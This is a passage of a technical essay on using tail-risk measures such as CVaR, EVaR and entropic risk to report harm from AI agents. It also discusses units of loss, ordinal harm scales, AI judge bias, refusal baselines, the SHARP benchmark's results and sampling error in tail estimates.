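The maximum depends only on the single worst outcome. Majumdar and Pavone accept it for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on a planned path. Akella and colleagues illustrate its effect on larger decisions with a rescue robot that must cross rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable route. For an AI agent, the largest loss in a test also tends to grow with the number of runs, so a developer who tests more looks worse. The maximum is suitable when nobody can defend any probabilities, or when the design must stay within a hard limit.

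Spectral measures take a weighted average of all outcomes, in which a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. Each is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. A reporter could, for example, take half the mean plus half of CVaR99, which gives about $73,300 for the thousand-run agent. Each of the ten worst runs then counts 101 times as much as any other run. This mixture suits readers who care about routine harm as well as disasters, or who can't agree on a tail fraction. It is harder to explain than CVaR, and someone still has to justify the weights.

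Entropic value at risk (EVaR) gives much more weight to the extremes. Its formula is

EVaR = the minimum over z > 0 of { (1/z) × ln( E[e^(zL)] / α ) }

In its dual representation, EVaR is the worst average loss over all models Q whose relative entropy with respect to the measured probabilities P is at most ln(1/α). Relative entropy is the average under Q of ln(Q/P), and it measures how far Q departs from P. Every model in CVaR's set meets this condition, so EVaR is never smaller than CVaR. It can be far larger, because the condition limits the total departure from P but not the change in any one outcome's probability. For the thousand-run agent, the worst model gives the million-dollar run a probability of about 53%, more than 500 times its measured probability, and EVaR95 is about $534,000.

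Akella and colleagues describe EVaR as the tightest upper bound on VaR and CVaR. That is true only among bounds that come from the Chernoff inequality, a standard limit on tail probabilities, since CVaR is itself a tighter bound on VaR. EVaR is convenient for optimizing a sum of many independent losses, because the exponential averages of the parts simply multiply. For a report based on 1,000 runs it is a poor choice, since a single run determines nearly the whole figure. It is also infinite for heavy-tailed losses without a cap, including many for which CVaR is finite. (CVaR breaks down as well if the mean is infinite.)

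The entropic risk measure looks similar but drops the tail fraction:

ρ(L) = (1/θ) × ln( E[e^(θL)] )

Here θ sets the degree of caution and has units of one over dollars. The measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but fails the other two axioms. Majumdar and Pavone note that it is popular in control theory. It suits someone who thinks large losses are disproportionately bad and can say at what scale this starts to matter. The score depends heavily on that scale. With θ at one per million dollars, the thousand-run agent scores about $2,260, not much more than the mean, but with θ at one per $100,000, it scores about $314,000.

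| Measure | What it weights | Thousand-run agent | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Every outcome, by its probability | $1,525 | Yes |
| VaR95 | One percentile | $0 | No |
| CVaR95 | The worst 5%, equally | $30,500 | Yes |
| Half mean, half CVaR99 (spectral) | Everything, with extra weight on the worst 1% | $73,300 | Yes |
| EVaR95 | Everything, with weights that grow exponentially with the loss | $534,000 | Yes |
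| Entropic risk, θ = 1 per $1,000,000 | The same, on a fixed dollar scale | $2,260 | No, but convex |
| Maximum | The worst outcome only | $1,000,000 | Yes |

### Majumdar and Pavone's case for robots

Roboticists often make a robot more cautious by reshaping its cost function, for instance by adding a large penalty for approaching a wall. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that careless reshaping can make a robot behave irrationally. They propose expressing costs in money and putting the caution into the risk measure, where people can inspect it. They argue that the certification agency's deposit should satisfy the four coherence axioms and two more.

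Comonotone additivity requires that ρ(L + L′) = ρ(L) + ρ(L′) when the losses L and L′ never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another. For example, if a second copy of an agent fails exactly when the first one does, the deposit required to cover both is the sum of the deposits required for each.

Law invariance requires two losses with the same distribution to have the same risk, so a tester can work from a loss table without recording which situation caused each loss. It also means that a per-run figure can't reveal a shared fault.

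Majumdar and Pavone call measures that satisfy all six axioms distortion risk metrics. These are the same as the spectral measures, so each one is a mixture of CVaRs. The axioms don't determine how cautious a regulator should be, since the mean and the maximum both satisfy them. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the mixture from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

The argument is strongest as a reason to reject some measures. A certification process should not use a measure that prefers a controller that is never better than the alternative, or that prefers a possible loss of ten billion to a loss of 3. The case for requiring all six axioms is weaker, as Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge. They imagine a humanoid robot with one penalty for leaning its torso and another for looking away from a target. The robot can't do these two things separately, so it is unclear what the sum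 of their separate risks would mean. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity should apply to such tasks.

Majumdar and Pavone also point out that CVaR can give inconsistent answers when decisions are made in stages. Suppose an agent's first step leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In one, it has a 10% chance of losing $100,000, and in the other a 2% chance of losing $250,000. CVaR95 is $100,000 in both. Before the first step, however, the agent has a 1% chance of losing $250,000 and a 5% chance of losing $100,000, which makes CVaR95 $130,000. An operator with a limit of $110,000 would forbid the run at the start but approve it one step later, whichever way the first step went. They propose applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, which gives $100,000 at every stage here. They admit this figure is harder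 to interpret. The problem matters much more for an operator who reassesses an agent during a run than for a tester who reports on finished runs.

### Whether doubling a catastrophe only doubles its badness

Positive homogeneity is easier to accept as a rule about units than as a claim about harm, because doubling a loss can more than double the harm. A company with $1,500,000 in reserve survives a loss of $1,000,000 but goes bankrupt after a loss of $2,000,000.

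Föllmer and Weber make this objection in terms of acceptable positions. Under a coherent measure, any multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable, however large, which they call "questionable from a financial point of view". An agency that accepts a deposit of $145,000 for the thousand-run agent would have to accept $145 million for a version with losses a thousand times larger. Its worst run would cost $1 billion, and the agency would need to find someone able to pay the remaining $855 million.

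Giving up positive homogeneity alone doesn't solve this. If L′ is the same loss as L, subadditivity says that ρ(2L) ≤ 2ρ(L), so it already rules out a doubled catastrophe being more than twice as bad. Föllmer and Weber therefore drop both axioms and require only convexity:

ρ(λL + (1 − λ)L′) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(L′) for λ between 0 and 1

Under convexity, the risk of a fixed stake spread across two systems is never more than the weighted average of their separate risks. If L′ is zero and has zero risk, convexity implies that ρ(2L) ≥ 2ρ(L), so doubling the losses at least doubles the risk. The risk can grow much faster than the losses. Under the entropic risk measure with θ at one per million dollars, doubling every loss of the thousand-run agent raises its risk from about $2,260 to $7,500, and multiplying every loss by ten raises it to about $3.1 million.

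In its dual representation, a convex measure subtracts a penalty from each model's average loss before taking the maximum, and the penalty is larger for less plausible models. For a coherent measure, the penalty is either zero or infinite, so each model either counts in full or is excluded. Degrees of plausibility seem closer to what an analyst believes, since few people would give full weight to a 20-fold error in a test and rule out a 21-fold error.

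The drawback of entropic risk is that a regulator can't add up separate figures to get a safe bound. Two copies of the thousand-run agent that always fail together have an entropic risk of $7,500, while their separate figures add up to only $4,520. A coherent measure therefore seems better for a published figure in dollars, with a separate statement of how large a loss the operator could pay. Another option is to score larger harms as disproportionately worse, although this is close to the reshaping of costs that Majumdar and Pavone warn against.

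### Whether pooling always deserves credit

Subadditivity allows the agency to ask for less when two systems share one deposit. In the two-system example, the deposit falls from $1,600,000 to $1,032,000. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* (2008) argues that such a reduction can be too large, because merging two insurers can increase the risk that their capital won't cover their losses.

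In the example, with separate deposits of $800,000, each failure leaves $200,000 unpaid, and the average unpaid amount is $16,000. With a pooled deposit, the agency can pay for one failure in full and falls short only if both systems fail. The average unpaid amount drops to about $1,550, so pooling is clearly worth the credit on average, although the largest possible gap grows from $400,000 to $968,000.

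Now suppose that the analyst was wrong about independence and that both systems always fail together. Separate deposits still leave $16,000 unpaid on average, but the pooled deposit of $1,032,000 leaves $968,000 unpaid in 4% of cases, or $38,720 on average. The error comes from the joint distribution the analyst entered rather than from CVaR, which would have been the full $1,600,000 with the right distribution. A smaller deposit for pooled systems is justified only as far as the evidence shows that their failures are separate, and there may be little such evidence for AI systems that share a base model.

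In *Bigger is not Always Safer*, Rau-Bredow raises a different objection, that bank mergers can create new risk, for instance through contagion when banks have lent to each other. This doesn't contradict the axiom, which compares the same losses counted separately and together, because a merger can change the losses themselves. But it is a serious warning about how people use the axiom. If one AI agent can act on another's output, the connected pair may do damage that neither does alone, and the sum of their separate CVaR figures is then no longer an upper bound on the pair's CVaR. The tester has to run the connected system and measure its losses directly.

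### Axioms that single out CVaR

Many measures are coherent, so coherence alone can't justify choosing CVaR. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2020) gives four axioms that justify the choice from a bank regulator's point of view. Wang and Zitikis keep monotonicity and law invariance and add two others. One of these, prudence, requires that a measure not understate the risk in the limit as an analyst's approximations approach the true loss.

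The fourth axiom, no reward for concentration, does most of the work. Wang and Zitikis define a tail event of a loss as a set of scenarios in which the loss is at least as large as in any scenario outside the set. The axiom says that there is some stress event, such as a financial crisis, for which

ρ(L + L′) = ρ(L) + ρ(L′) whenever L and L′ both have it as a tail event

The axiom allows no discount for systems that fail in the same emergency, however their losses vary within it, which is a stronger requirement than comonotone additivity. Suppose two AI agents do harm only during a cloud outage, which has a probability of 5%. In half of the outages the first agent causes $1,000,000 in losses and the second causes $200,000, and in the other half the amounts are reversed. Each agent has a CVaR95 of $600,000. Together they cause $1,200,000 in losses in every outage, so their joint CVaR95 is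 exactly the sum, with no discount for the partial offset. A spectral measure made of half CVaR95 and half CVaR97.5 is also comonotone additive, but it gives $800,000 for each agent and only $1,200,000 for the pair, a discount of $400,000.

Wang and Zitikis prove that any risk measure satisfying all four axioms must be CVaR multiplied by a constant. They derive subadditivity instead of assuming it. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) also derives it for CVaR, within a framework that includes the entropic risk measure.

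The objection about scale still applies to CVaR despite this result. Any loss shares its tail events with itself, so the axiom of no reward for concentration implies that doubling a loss exactly doubles its risk. Anyone who rejects positive homogeneity has to reject this axiom too. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also describes the axiom as quite strong, because it requires risks to add up, which makes no sense for a measure that only ranks systems or assigns them grades.

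Concentration aversion replaces additivity with a comparison between portfolios. If the distribution of each loss is held fixed, a portfolio whose worst losses all occur in the same stress event must be at least as risky as any other portfolio of those losses. On its own, this condition allows any measure that depends only on CVaR and the mean and rises with CVaR. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and the same condition on approximations leaves only CVaR. Concentration aversion is a better foundation for reporting AI harm because a regulator can agree that simultaneous failures are the worst kind without accepting that risks are additive.

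The tail fraction is the probability of the stress event. Both theorems hold for any tail fraction strictly between 0 and 1, so they don't determine which value to use. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, uses 2.5% for market risk, where it replaced VaR99 with CVaR97.5. A regulator of AI systems would have to choose its own tail fraction.

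## Scoring harm and choosing the unit of loss

The thousand-run example began with a table of dollar losses. To produce such a table, someone has to decide what counts as one outcome, how to score its harm, where to set zero, how large a loss could be and which tail fraction to use. These choices can change a CVaR figure more than any statistical refinement, and readers can't recover them from the figure alone.

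### What counts as one outcome

In *R-BED*, a procedure for authorizing AI systems, Srivastava (2026) asks evaluators to fix one unit of exposure, such as a request, session, transaction or decision, and to state it with every rate or loss.

| Unit | In its favor | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Cheap to score in large numbers | Misses damage that several actions do together |
| Prompt | Every system can face the same set | The result depends on who picked the prompts |
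| Agent run | Covers a whole task and its side effects | Runs differ in length, and damage can surface later |
| User | Adds up repeated harm to one person | Needs records that link runs to people |
| Vehicle-mile | Allows comparison with human drivers | Mixes easy miles with hard ones |
| Year | Matches budgets and reserves | A system yields one observation a year |

Suppose each run of the thousand-run agent has ten steps, and a single step does all the damage in each harmful run. The worst 5% of the 10,000 steps is 500 steps, so CVaR95 per step is $1,525,000 / 500 = $3,050. That is a tenth of the figure per run, although the agent and the damage are the same. A developer can therefore lower the reported CVaR by dividing runs into smaller units.

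*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula for converting a chance of harm per step, h, into a chance per run of T steps:

P(harm in a run) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

When h is 0.4%, the chance is 3.9% over ten steps and 7.7% over twenty. Doubling the number of steps therefore slightly less than doubles the chance, although the paper describes the growth as faster than proportional. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky whatever happened before, which is doubtful for an agent whose mistakes can lead to further mistakes.

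For agents, I think the run is the best default unit of loss. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for agents, scores the whole run because the harm lies in changed files, payments and messages, which the agent's final reply may not mention. But a single run can be too short. If an attacker plants a false rule in an agent's memory on Monday and the agent follows it on Friday, a run-by-run table either attributes the damage to Friday's run or misses it. Testers then need to score the linked runs as one outcome.

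Testers who sample several responses to each prompt must also decide whether to average the losses within a prompt before calculating tail risk. If one response in ten does $10,000 of damage and the others do none, the prompt's average loss is $1,000, and the tail calculation uses that figure instead of the $10,000 loss. Averaging within a prompt is suitable for finding which prompts are dangerous, but not for measuring how bad a single response can be.

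### Why CVaR needs more than an order

CVaR averages the worst losses, so it needs a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in harm. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the operations they support. An ordinal scale only puts things in order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also has equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero as well. Survey answers are usually ordinal. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) points out that we don't know whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral". Similarly, we don't know whether the difference in harm between grades 8 and 7 is the same as between grades 7 and 6.

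An interval scale is enough to rank systems by CVaR, because CVaR is translation invariant and positively homogeneous. Claiming that one tail is twice as bad as another requires a ratio scale. An ordinal scale is not enough for either, because any relabeling of the harm scores that keeps their order is equally valid, and some relabelings reverse the CVaR ranking.

We can grade the five loss levels in the thousand-run example from 0 to 4. A hypothetical second agent loses $10,000, which is grade 2, in 50 of 1,000 runs and nothing in the rest.

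| | Thousand-run agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR95 in dollars | $30,500 | $10,000 |
| CVaR95 in grades | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The first agent's tail is three times as bad as the second's in dollars, but the second's looks worse in grades. VaR is better than CVaR in this respect because it is a percentile, and relabeling the outcomes without reordering them doesn't change which run sits at the 95th percentile. For ordinal harms, Srivastava recommends reporting the probability of reaching each level. If one system's share of outcomes at or above each grade is no larger than another's, its CVaR is no higher on any scale that keeps the grades in order. Neither agent meets this condition, because the second has more runs at grade 2 or above (5% against 1.5%) and the first has more at grade 3 or above (0.5% against none). Which agent has the higher CVaR therefore depends on the spacing of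 the grades, which someone has to justify.

This mistake is very common outside AI. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales and found that every one that analyzed ordinal data treated the answers as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false effects, hide real ones and reverse the order of two means, and that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't help. They recommend models that estimate the spacing between grades. Studies going back to the 1930s have found standard tests on means robust to such data, which is a respectable defense of the usual practice. I don't find it reassuring for CVaR, because CVaR depends on a few outcomes at the top of the scale and therefore on the spacing of a few grades.

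Several AI safety scores have this defect:

- *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) grades runs of computer-use agents from 0 to 100. A clumsy but harmless run gets 25 and a fully harmful one gets 100. An agent that is always clumsy therefore has the same average as one that does full harm in a quarter of its runs and is perfect in the rest.
- *SciHazard* (2026) multiplies a hazard grade from 1 to 5 by the sum of two other grades, each from 1 to 4, and divides by 8. A barely usable answer to a question of the highest hazard scores 5 × 2 / 8 = 1.25, and so does a fairly usable answer to a question at hazard level 2.
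- *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a provider that multiplies grades for frequency, duration, detectability and so on into a risk score from 1 to 64. The reviewers could not work out how the provider arrived at the grades.

### Money, injuries and severity classes

Money is a ratio scale, so an analyst can add the loss from a deleted database to the loss from a fraudulent payment and compare the total with a reserve. It works well for damage that someone will repair or compensate, but less well for a death or a loss of privacy, where the main dispute is over the price itself. Losing the same amount can also harm people differently, since $1,000 is a nuisance to one user and a month's rent to another. *CENTRY* (2026), which defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, similarly says that the loss has to be specified or calibrated for each domain.

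Counts of deaths, people affected or hours of outage are also ratio scales, and they don't require putting a price on harm. A CVaR99 of three people injured means that the worst 1% of outcomes injure three people on average. But a count of injured people gives a bruise the same weight as a lost limb, and adding injuries to deaths still requires choosing weights.

Severity classes are the easiest unit to use because reviewers can assign them from a written description, but they are also the hardest to average. Some developers attach weights, as in *Recursive Governance* (2026), which weights an agent's tools from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. In a plain sum, ten internal queries count as much as one wire transfer. The paper notes that such a sum could rank a read-only indexer with dozens of endpoints among the riskiest agents, and replaces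 it with a bounded formula.

Srivastava keeps the categories separate and does not assign monetary values to non-monetary harms to add them to financial ones. This avoids false precision, but a run that is moderately bad in four categories may not appear in the tail of any of them, and a reader may face four conflicting rankings. A reasonable compromise is to report separate CVaR figures for financial losses and injuries and, for severity classes, the share of runs at or above each level. Anyone who needs a single number should publish the weights and repeat the calculation with a different set.

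### SHARP, a tail benchmark built on grades

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) built a benchmark for social harm around CVaR95. They collected one response from each of 11 language models to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts, some of which came from an existing test of bias. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded every response without knowing which model wrote it. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

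The judges answer yes-or-no questions and give grades from 1 to 10. SHARP converts a grade x to (x − 1)/9, which assumes equal steps, and combines the results into four scores between 0 and 1, for bias (B), fairness (F), ethics (E) and epistemic reliability (K), meaning whether the response is factually sound. Fixed weights enter at this stage. In the bias score, for instance, intensity counts for 65% and the number of affected categories for 35%. Abhishek and colleagues openly describe these weights as value judgments that others may change. After merging the three judges' scores, they combine the four dimensions:

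H = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − F)(1 − E)(1 − K)

L = −ln(1 − H)

H would be the probability of at least one harm if the four scores were independent probabilities, which Abhishek and colleagues say they are not. L, the cumulative log-risk, spreads out values of H near 1. If all four scores are 0.5, H is 0.94 and L is 2.77. SHARP's main statistic is the CVaR95 of L, which is the average of L over roughly the worst 45 prompts for each model.

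| Model | Mean of L | CVaR95 of L | 95% interval for CVaR95 of L | CVaR95 of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 1.31 to 2.00 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 3.15 to 3.83 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 3.30 to 4.25 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 3.48 to 4.27 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 3.34 to 4.67 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 6.89 to 10.17 | 0.998 |

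CVaR95 ranges from 1.69 to 8.40 across the 11 models. Abhishek and colleagues highlight Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have nearly equal means (0.46 and 0.45) but CVaR95 values of 3.50 and 3.78. The ratio of CVaR95 to the mean differs between models, since the worst 5% of prompts account for 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk but only 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's.

Still, CVaR95 and the mean rank the models in almost the same order. That pair is the only one of the 55 possible pairs that they order differently, and the intervals for the two models overlap widely. Abhishek and colleagues also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip" between mean and tail, but in their table the two rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Their claim that models differ much more in the tail than on average is true in absolute units, but as a ratio the means differ more, by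 a factor of 14 compared with 5 for CVaR95.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the 901 prompts at random 10,000 times and recalculates everything. It separates 44 of the 55 pairs of models, so Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers instead of a strict ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest tier to itself, and the two Llama models at the top can't be told apart. Tiers are a sensible way to present the results, but the bootstrap accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for errors by the judges or variation between repeated responses.

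#### The same prompts on two scales

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly lower CVaR95 than Qwen3-235B on the log scale (3.868 against 3.895) but a higher one on the probability scale (0.971 against 0.967). Because L always rises with H, each model's prompts have the same order and the same tail on both scales. The models' ranking changes only because the spacing between values differs.

Suppose one model's tail has two prompts with H at 0.90 and 0.999, and another model's tail has two prompts with H at 0.96. The first model has the lower average H (0.950 against 0.960) but the higher average L (4.61 against 3.22), because raising H from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much log-risk as raising it from 0 to 0.90.

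The reversal in SHARP could easily be noise, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two models on the log scale runs from −0.89 to 0.65. Gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat also swap places if the tail uses each prompt's highest single dimension, and the bootstrap shows no clear difference between them either. The overall ranking is fairly stable across scales, but the sizes of the gaps change, so the meaning of statements such as "more than a threefold increase in worst-case compounded harm" depends on the scale.

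Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are ordinal and that their conclusions concern relative behavior under one protocol, which used single-turn, mostly English and Western-centric prompts and didn't check the scores against human graders. But CVaR is an average, and averaging ordinal scores assumes a spacing between them that the scale doesn't define, even when the results are used only for comparison.

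### Judging errors at the severe end

If a judge misses the million-dollar run in the thousand-run example but scores the other 999 correctly, CVaR99 falls from $145,000 to $46,000. If it instead scores ten harmless runs as $100,000 losses, CVaR99 rises to $190,000. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a tail figure.

AI judges seem to be least reliable on the most severe harms, which are the ones CVaR averages. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-question hate speech scale that researchers had calibrated on 11,143 people. Scores calibrated on the models' answers alone ranked the comments nearly the same way as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But comments had to be much more extreme for the models to register dehumanization, violence or genocide than for people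 to do so. The models' answer categories for those three questions were also out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a worse comment. The models still agreed well with each other about violence, so agreement among judges doesn't prove that the scale works.

Judges can also be biased towards particular models. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, analyzed the GPT-4 judge of MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. They estimated that it favored models from its own provider by 0.411 on the log-odds scale, enough to give one of those models a 60% chance of winning an otherwise even comparison. Adding more comparisons would narrow the interval around the result but leave the bias in place. Their estimate is for general quality, not harm, but a similar bias could affect SHARP because two of its three judges were also among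 the models it tested. Removing GPT-5.1 from SHARP's panel left the ranking unchanged, while removing either of the other judges reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. The judges agreed only moderately on which prompts produced the worst responses.

SHARP merges the judges' scores with a formula that leans towards the harshest one. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 0.9, the merged score is 0.68, while the average is 0.30. This helps catch a harm that only one judge notices, but it also carries one judge's false alarms into the tail. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes another weakness of numeric grades, that language models bunch their answers around a few values. A catastrophe may then get the same grade as an ordinary failure.

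Human reviewers can recheck every outcome in the tail because there are few, but this catches only false alarms. To find harm that the judge missed, they also need to recheck a random sample of the outcomes it scored as safe.

### Refusals and the position of zero

An AI system that declines every task does no direct damage. SciHazard gives refusals a score of zero, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that refusals and evasive answers may explain some of SHARP's low scores. If the thousand-run agent refused a random half of its tasks, its CVaR95 would fall to $15,250 even though it was no more careful. Calculating CVaR over completed runs restores the $30,500 figure but gives no credit to an agent that refuses only the dangerous tasks. Li and colleagues score safety and usefulness separately for this reason. Reports should give a tail figure alongside the share of legitimate tasks that the system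 completed.

Whether a refusal should get a harm score of zero depends on what would have happened otherwise. Refusing to explain the symptoms of a stroke might harm someone, while refusing to help with a poisoning does not. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure benefit and harm against the outcome with no agent deployed. They reject the best possible outcome as a reference point because an agent can fall short of it and still do good. Measuring from the worst possible outcome would compare the agent with a malicious one, which is not their main concern.

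To measure how bad a harmful result is, they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, like a city in a computer game replaced by random blocks. With V for the agent's expected performance, V₀ for the no-agent baseline and V⊥ for the orthogonal value, performance is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥)

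In the grid-world example, the no-agent baseline V₀ is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value V⊥ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. The definition applies to expected performance rather than to single outcomes. Nobody can calculate the orthogonal value of a real company or country, but a tester can still use the no-agent baseline.

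Srivastava similarly defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss without it, which is negative when the system helps. Suppose each harmless run of the thousand-run agent saves $50. The mean falls from $1,525 to $1,477, but CVaR95 falls only to $30,490, because only ten of the 50 runs in the tail are harmless.

A baseline that varies from case to case has a larger effect. Suppose an agent and a human clerk each lose $100,000 in 1% of cases, but never in the same case. Each has a CVaR95 of $20,000, so the difference is zero. But if we first subtract the clerk's loss from the agent's in each case, the CVaR95 of the result is $20,000, because 1% of customers lose $100,000 that they would have kept with the clerk. Comparing the two CVaRs suits a regulator who cares about the overall pattern of harm. Subtracting case by case suits someone who must answer to those customers,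 but it requires knowing how both the agent and the clerk would have handled the same case, which is rarely possible outside a test.

### The cap and the tail fraction

The cap should come from what the system is able to do, because the largest loss in a sample shows only what has happened so far. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses the term "blast radius" for the records, accounts or dollars within an action's reach. If payment software limits the thousand-run agent to 100 payments per run of at most $100,000 each, its direct payments in a run can't exceed $10,000,000. Srivastava requires software outside the model to enforce such limits, because a model that has gone wrong may not follow its instructions. A payment limit doesn't cap every kind of harm. An agent that can also read customer records could cause a much larger loss by leaking them.

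Some scoring methods contain a cap that nobody chose to reflect the severity of harm. SHARP adds one-millionth inside its logarithm to avoid infinite values, so a dimension with the maximum score contributes 13.8 to L. With one-billionth, it would contribute 20.7. If one of the worst 45 prompts had the maximum score in one dimension, this change would raise CVaR95 by about 0.15, five times the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

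Money recovered after an incident also needs care, because the recovery rate can differ between runs. Suppose the operator recovers 90% of the damage from every harmful run except the million-dollar one, where it recovers nothing. CVaR95 after recovery is $21,050, but applying the 90% rate to every run would give $3,050. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives a reason to expect recovery to be worst when the loss is largest, since a capable attacker deletes logs and races the repair team.

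The tail fraction has meaning only together with the unit. For an agent that makes 1,000 runs a day, the worst 5% of runs means 50 runs every day, while the worst 5% of years means one year in twenty. A company setting aside reserves needs the tail over years, and a customer deciding whether to trust the agent with one task needs the tail over runs. In SHARP's results, moving the fraction from 5% to 10% or 2.5% swaps only one neighboring pair of models. That stability is specific to its scores and prompts, and the thousand-run agent's CVaR rises from $30,500 to $145,000 when the fraction falls from 5% to 1%. A developer should therefore fix the unit, scale, baseline and tail fraction before seeing the results and learning which choices would be most flattering.

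## Estimating the tail average from a small sample

The thousand-run table has so far stood for the whole distribution of losses, but in practice it would be a sample. Another 1,000 runs of the same agent could easily contain no million-dollar run, or three. The tester wants the CVaR of all the runs the agent might make and has to estimate it from the sample.

The standard method, called the plug-in estimate, treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution. The tester averages the worst runs up to the tail count, as in the calculations so far, and gives the last run partial weight if the tail count isn't a whole number. Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, call this method historical simulation, its name in finance, and cite a study in which 60% of the US banks examined used it.

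The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of runs in the tail than on the total number of runs. *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* cites an observation by Chen (2008) that the number of runs in the tail is the effective sample size for CVaR. A test of 1,000 runs therefore has an effective sample size of 50 at the 5% level and ten at the 1% level. For this agent, even 50 is an overstatement, because ten of those runs caused no loss and one caused two-thirds of the total.

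The tail count also assumes that runs are independent. If a tester ran each of 100 scenarios ten times and each scenario gave the same loss every time, 50 tail runs would provide only five separate pieces of evidence. Banks have a similar problem when they calculate ten-day losses from overlapping windows, because each day's loss enters ten of them. Danielsson and Zhou prove that, for heavy-tailed losses in large samples, this overlap makes the variance of the tail estimate ten times what it would be with the same number of independent observations. Cutting a long agent log into overlapping episodes is likely to increase the variance in a similar way.

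### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula gives a two-line proof:

E[estimate] = E[ minimum over x of { x + (average excess over x in the sample) / α } ]

≤ minimum over x of { x + E[max(L − x, 0)] / α } = CVaR

For any fixed threshold x, the average excess over x in a sample is an unbiased estimate of the true average excess. But the tail-average estimate uses the x that gives the smallest result for that sample, and the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values.

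This bias is usually small. Suppose the thousand-run table gives the true probabilities and the tester makes only 20 runs. The 5% tail then contains one run, so the estimate of CVaR95 is the largest loss. Over many such tests, this estimate averages about $29,300, 4% below the true $30,500. With 1,000 runs, the estimates fall below the true values by an average of about $3 for CVaR95 and $300 for CVaR99. In Danielsson and Zhou's simulations of heavy-tailed losses, the average estimate of CVaR97.5 was within about 1% of the true value, even with 300 observations.

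But a tester runs only one test, and its result can be very far from the average. If each run has a 0.1% chance of a million-dollar loss, the number of such losses in 1,000 runs will vary from test to test. The figures below assume that the other harmful runs occur as often as in the original table.

| Million-dollar runs in the sample | Share of tests | Estimate of CVaR95 | Estimate of CVaR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
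| None | 37% | $10,500 | $46,000 |
| One | 37% | $30,500 | $145,000 |
| Two | 18% | $50,500 | $244,000 |
| Three or more | 8% | $70,500 or more | $343,000 or more |

A few very high estimates balance a larger number of low ones. When chance variation in the smaller losses is also included, about 56% of tests would give a CVaR95 below the true value. A developer who tests once and publishes the result is therefore more likely to understate the tail average than to overstate it, even if they did nothing wrong.

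The first row also shows how much the original figures depend on a single run. It is roughly what the tester would report after dropping the worst run, perhaps as a suspected glitch in the test environment. Both figures fall by about two-thirds, although the other 999 runs haven't changed. Replacing a harmless run with another loss at the $10,000,000 cap would have raised CVaR95 to $230,500.

### Standard errors under a heavy tail

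A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For CVaR, Danielsson and Zhou derive it for heavy-tailed losses, where the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like x to the power −a. The number a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. When a is 3, doubling a large loss makes it eight times rarer. With a tail count of k, and a sample large enough for the approximation to hold,

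standard error / CVaR ≈ √( 2(a − 1) / (a²(a − 2)k) )

For a tail index of 3, the square root simplifies to 0.667/√k, which is 9% for a tail count of 50 and 21% for a tail count of 10. The formula for VaR at the same level is 1/(a√k).

| Tail index | VaR, tail count 50 | CVaR, tail count 50 | VaR, tail count 10 | CVaR, tail count 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
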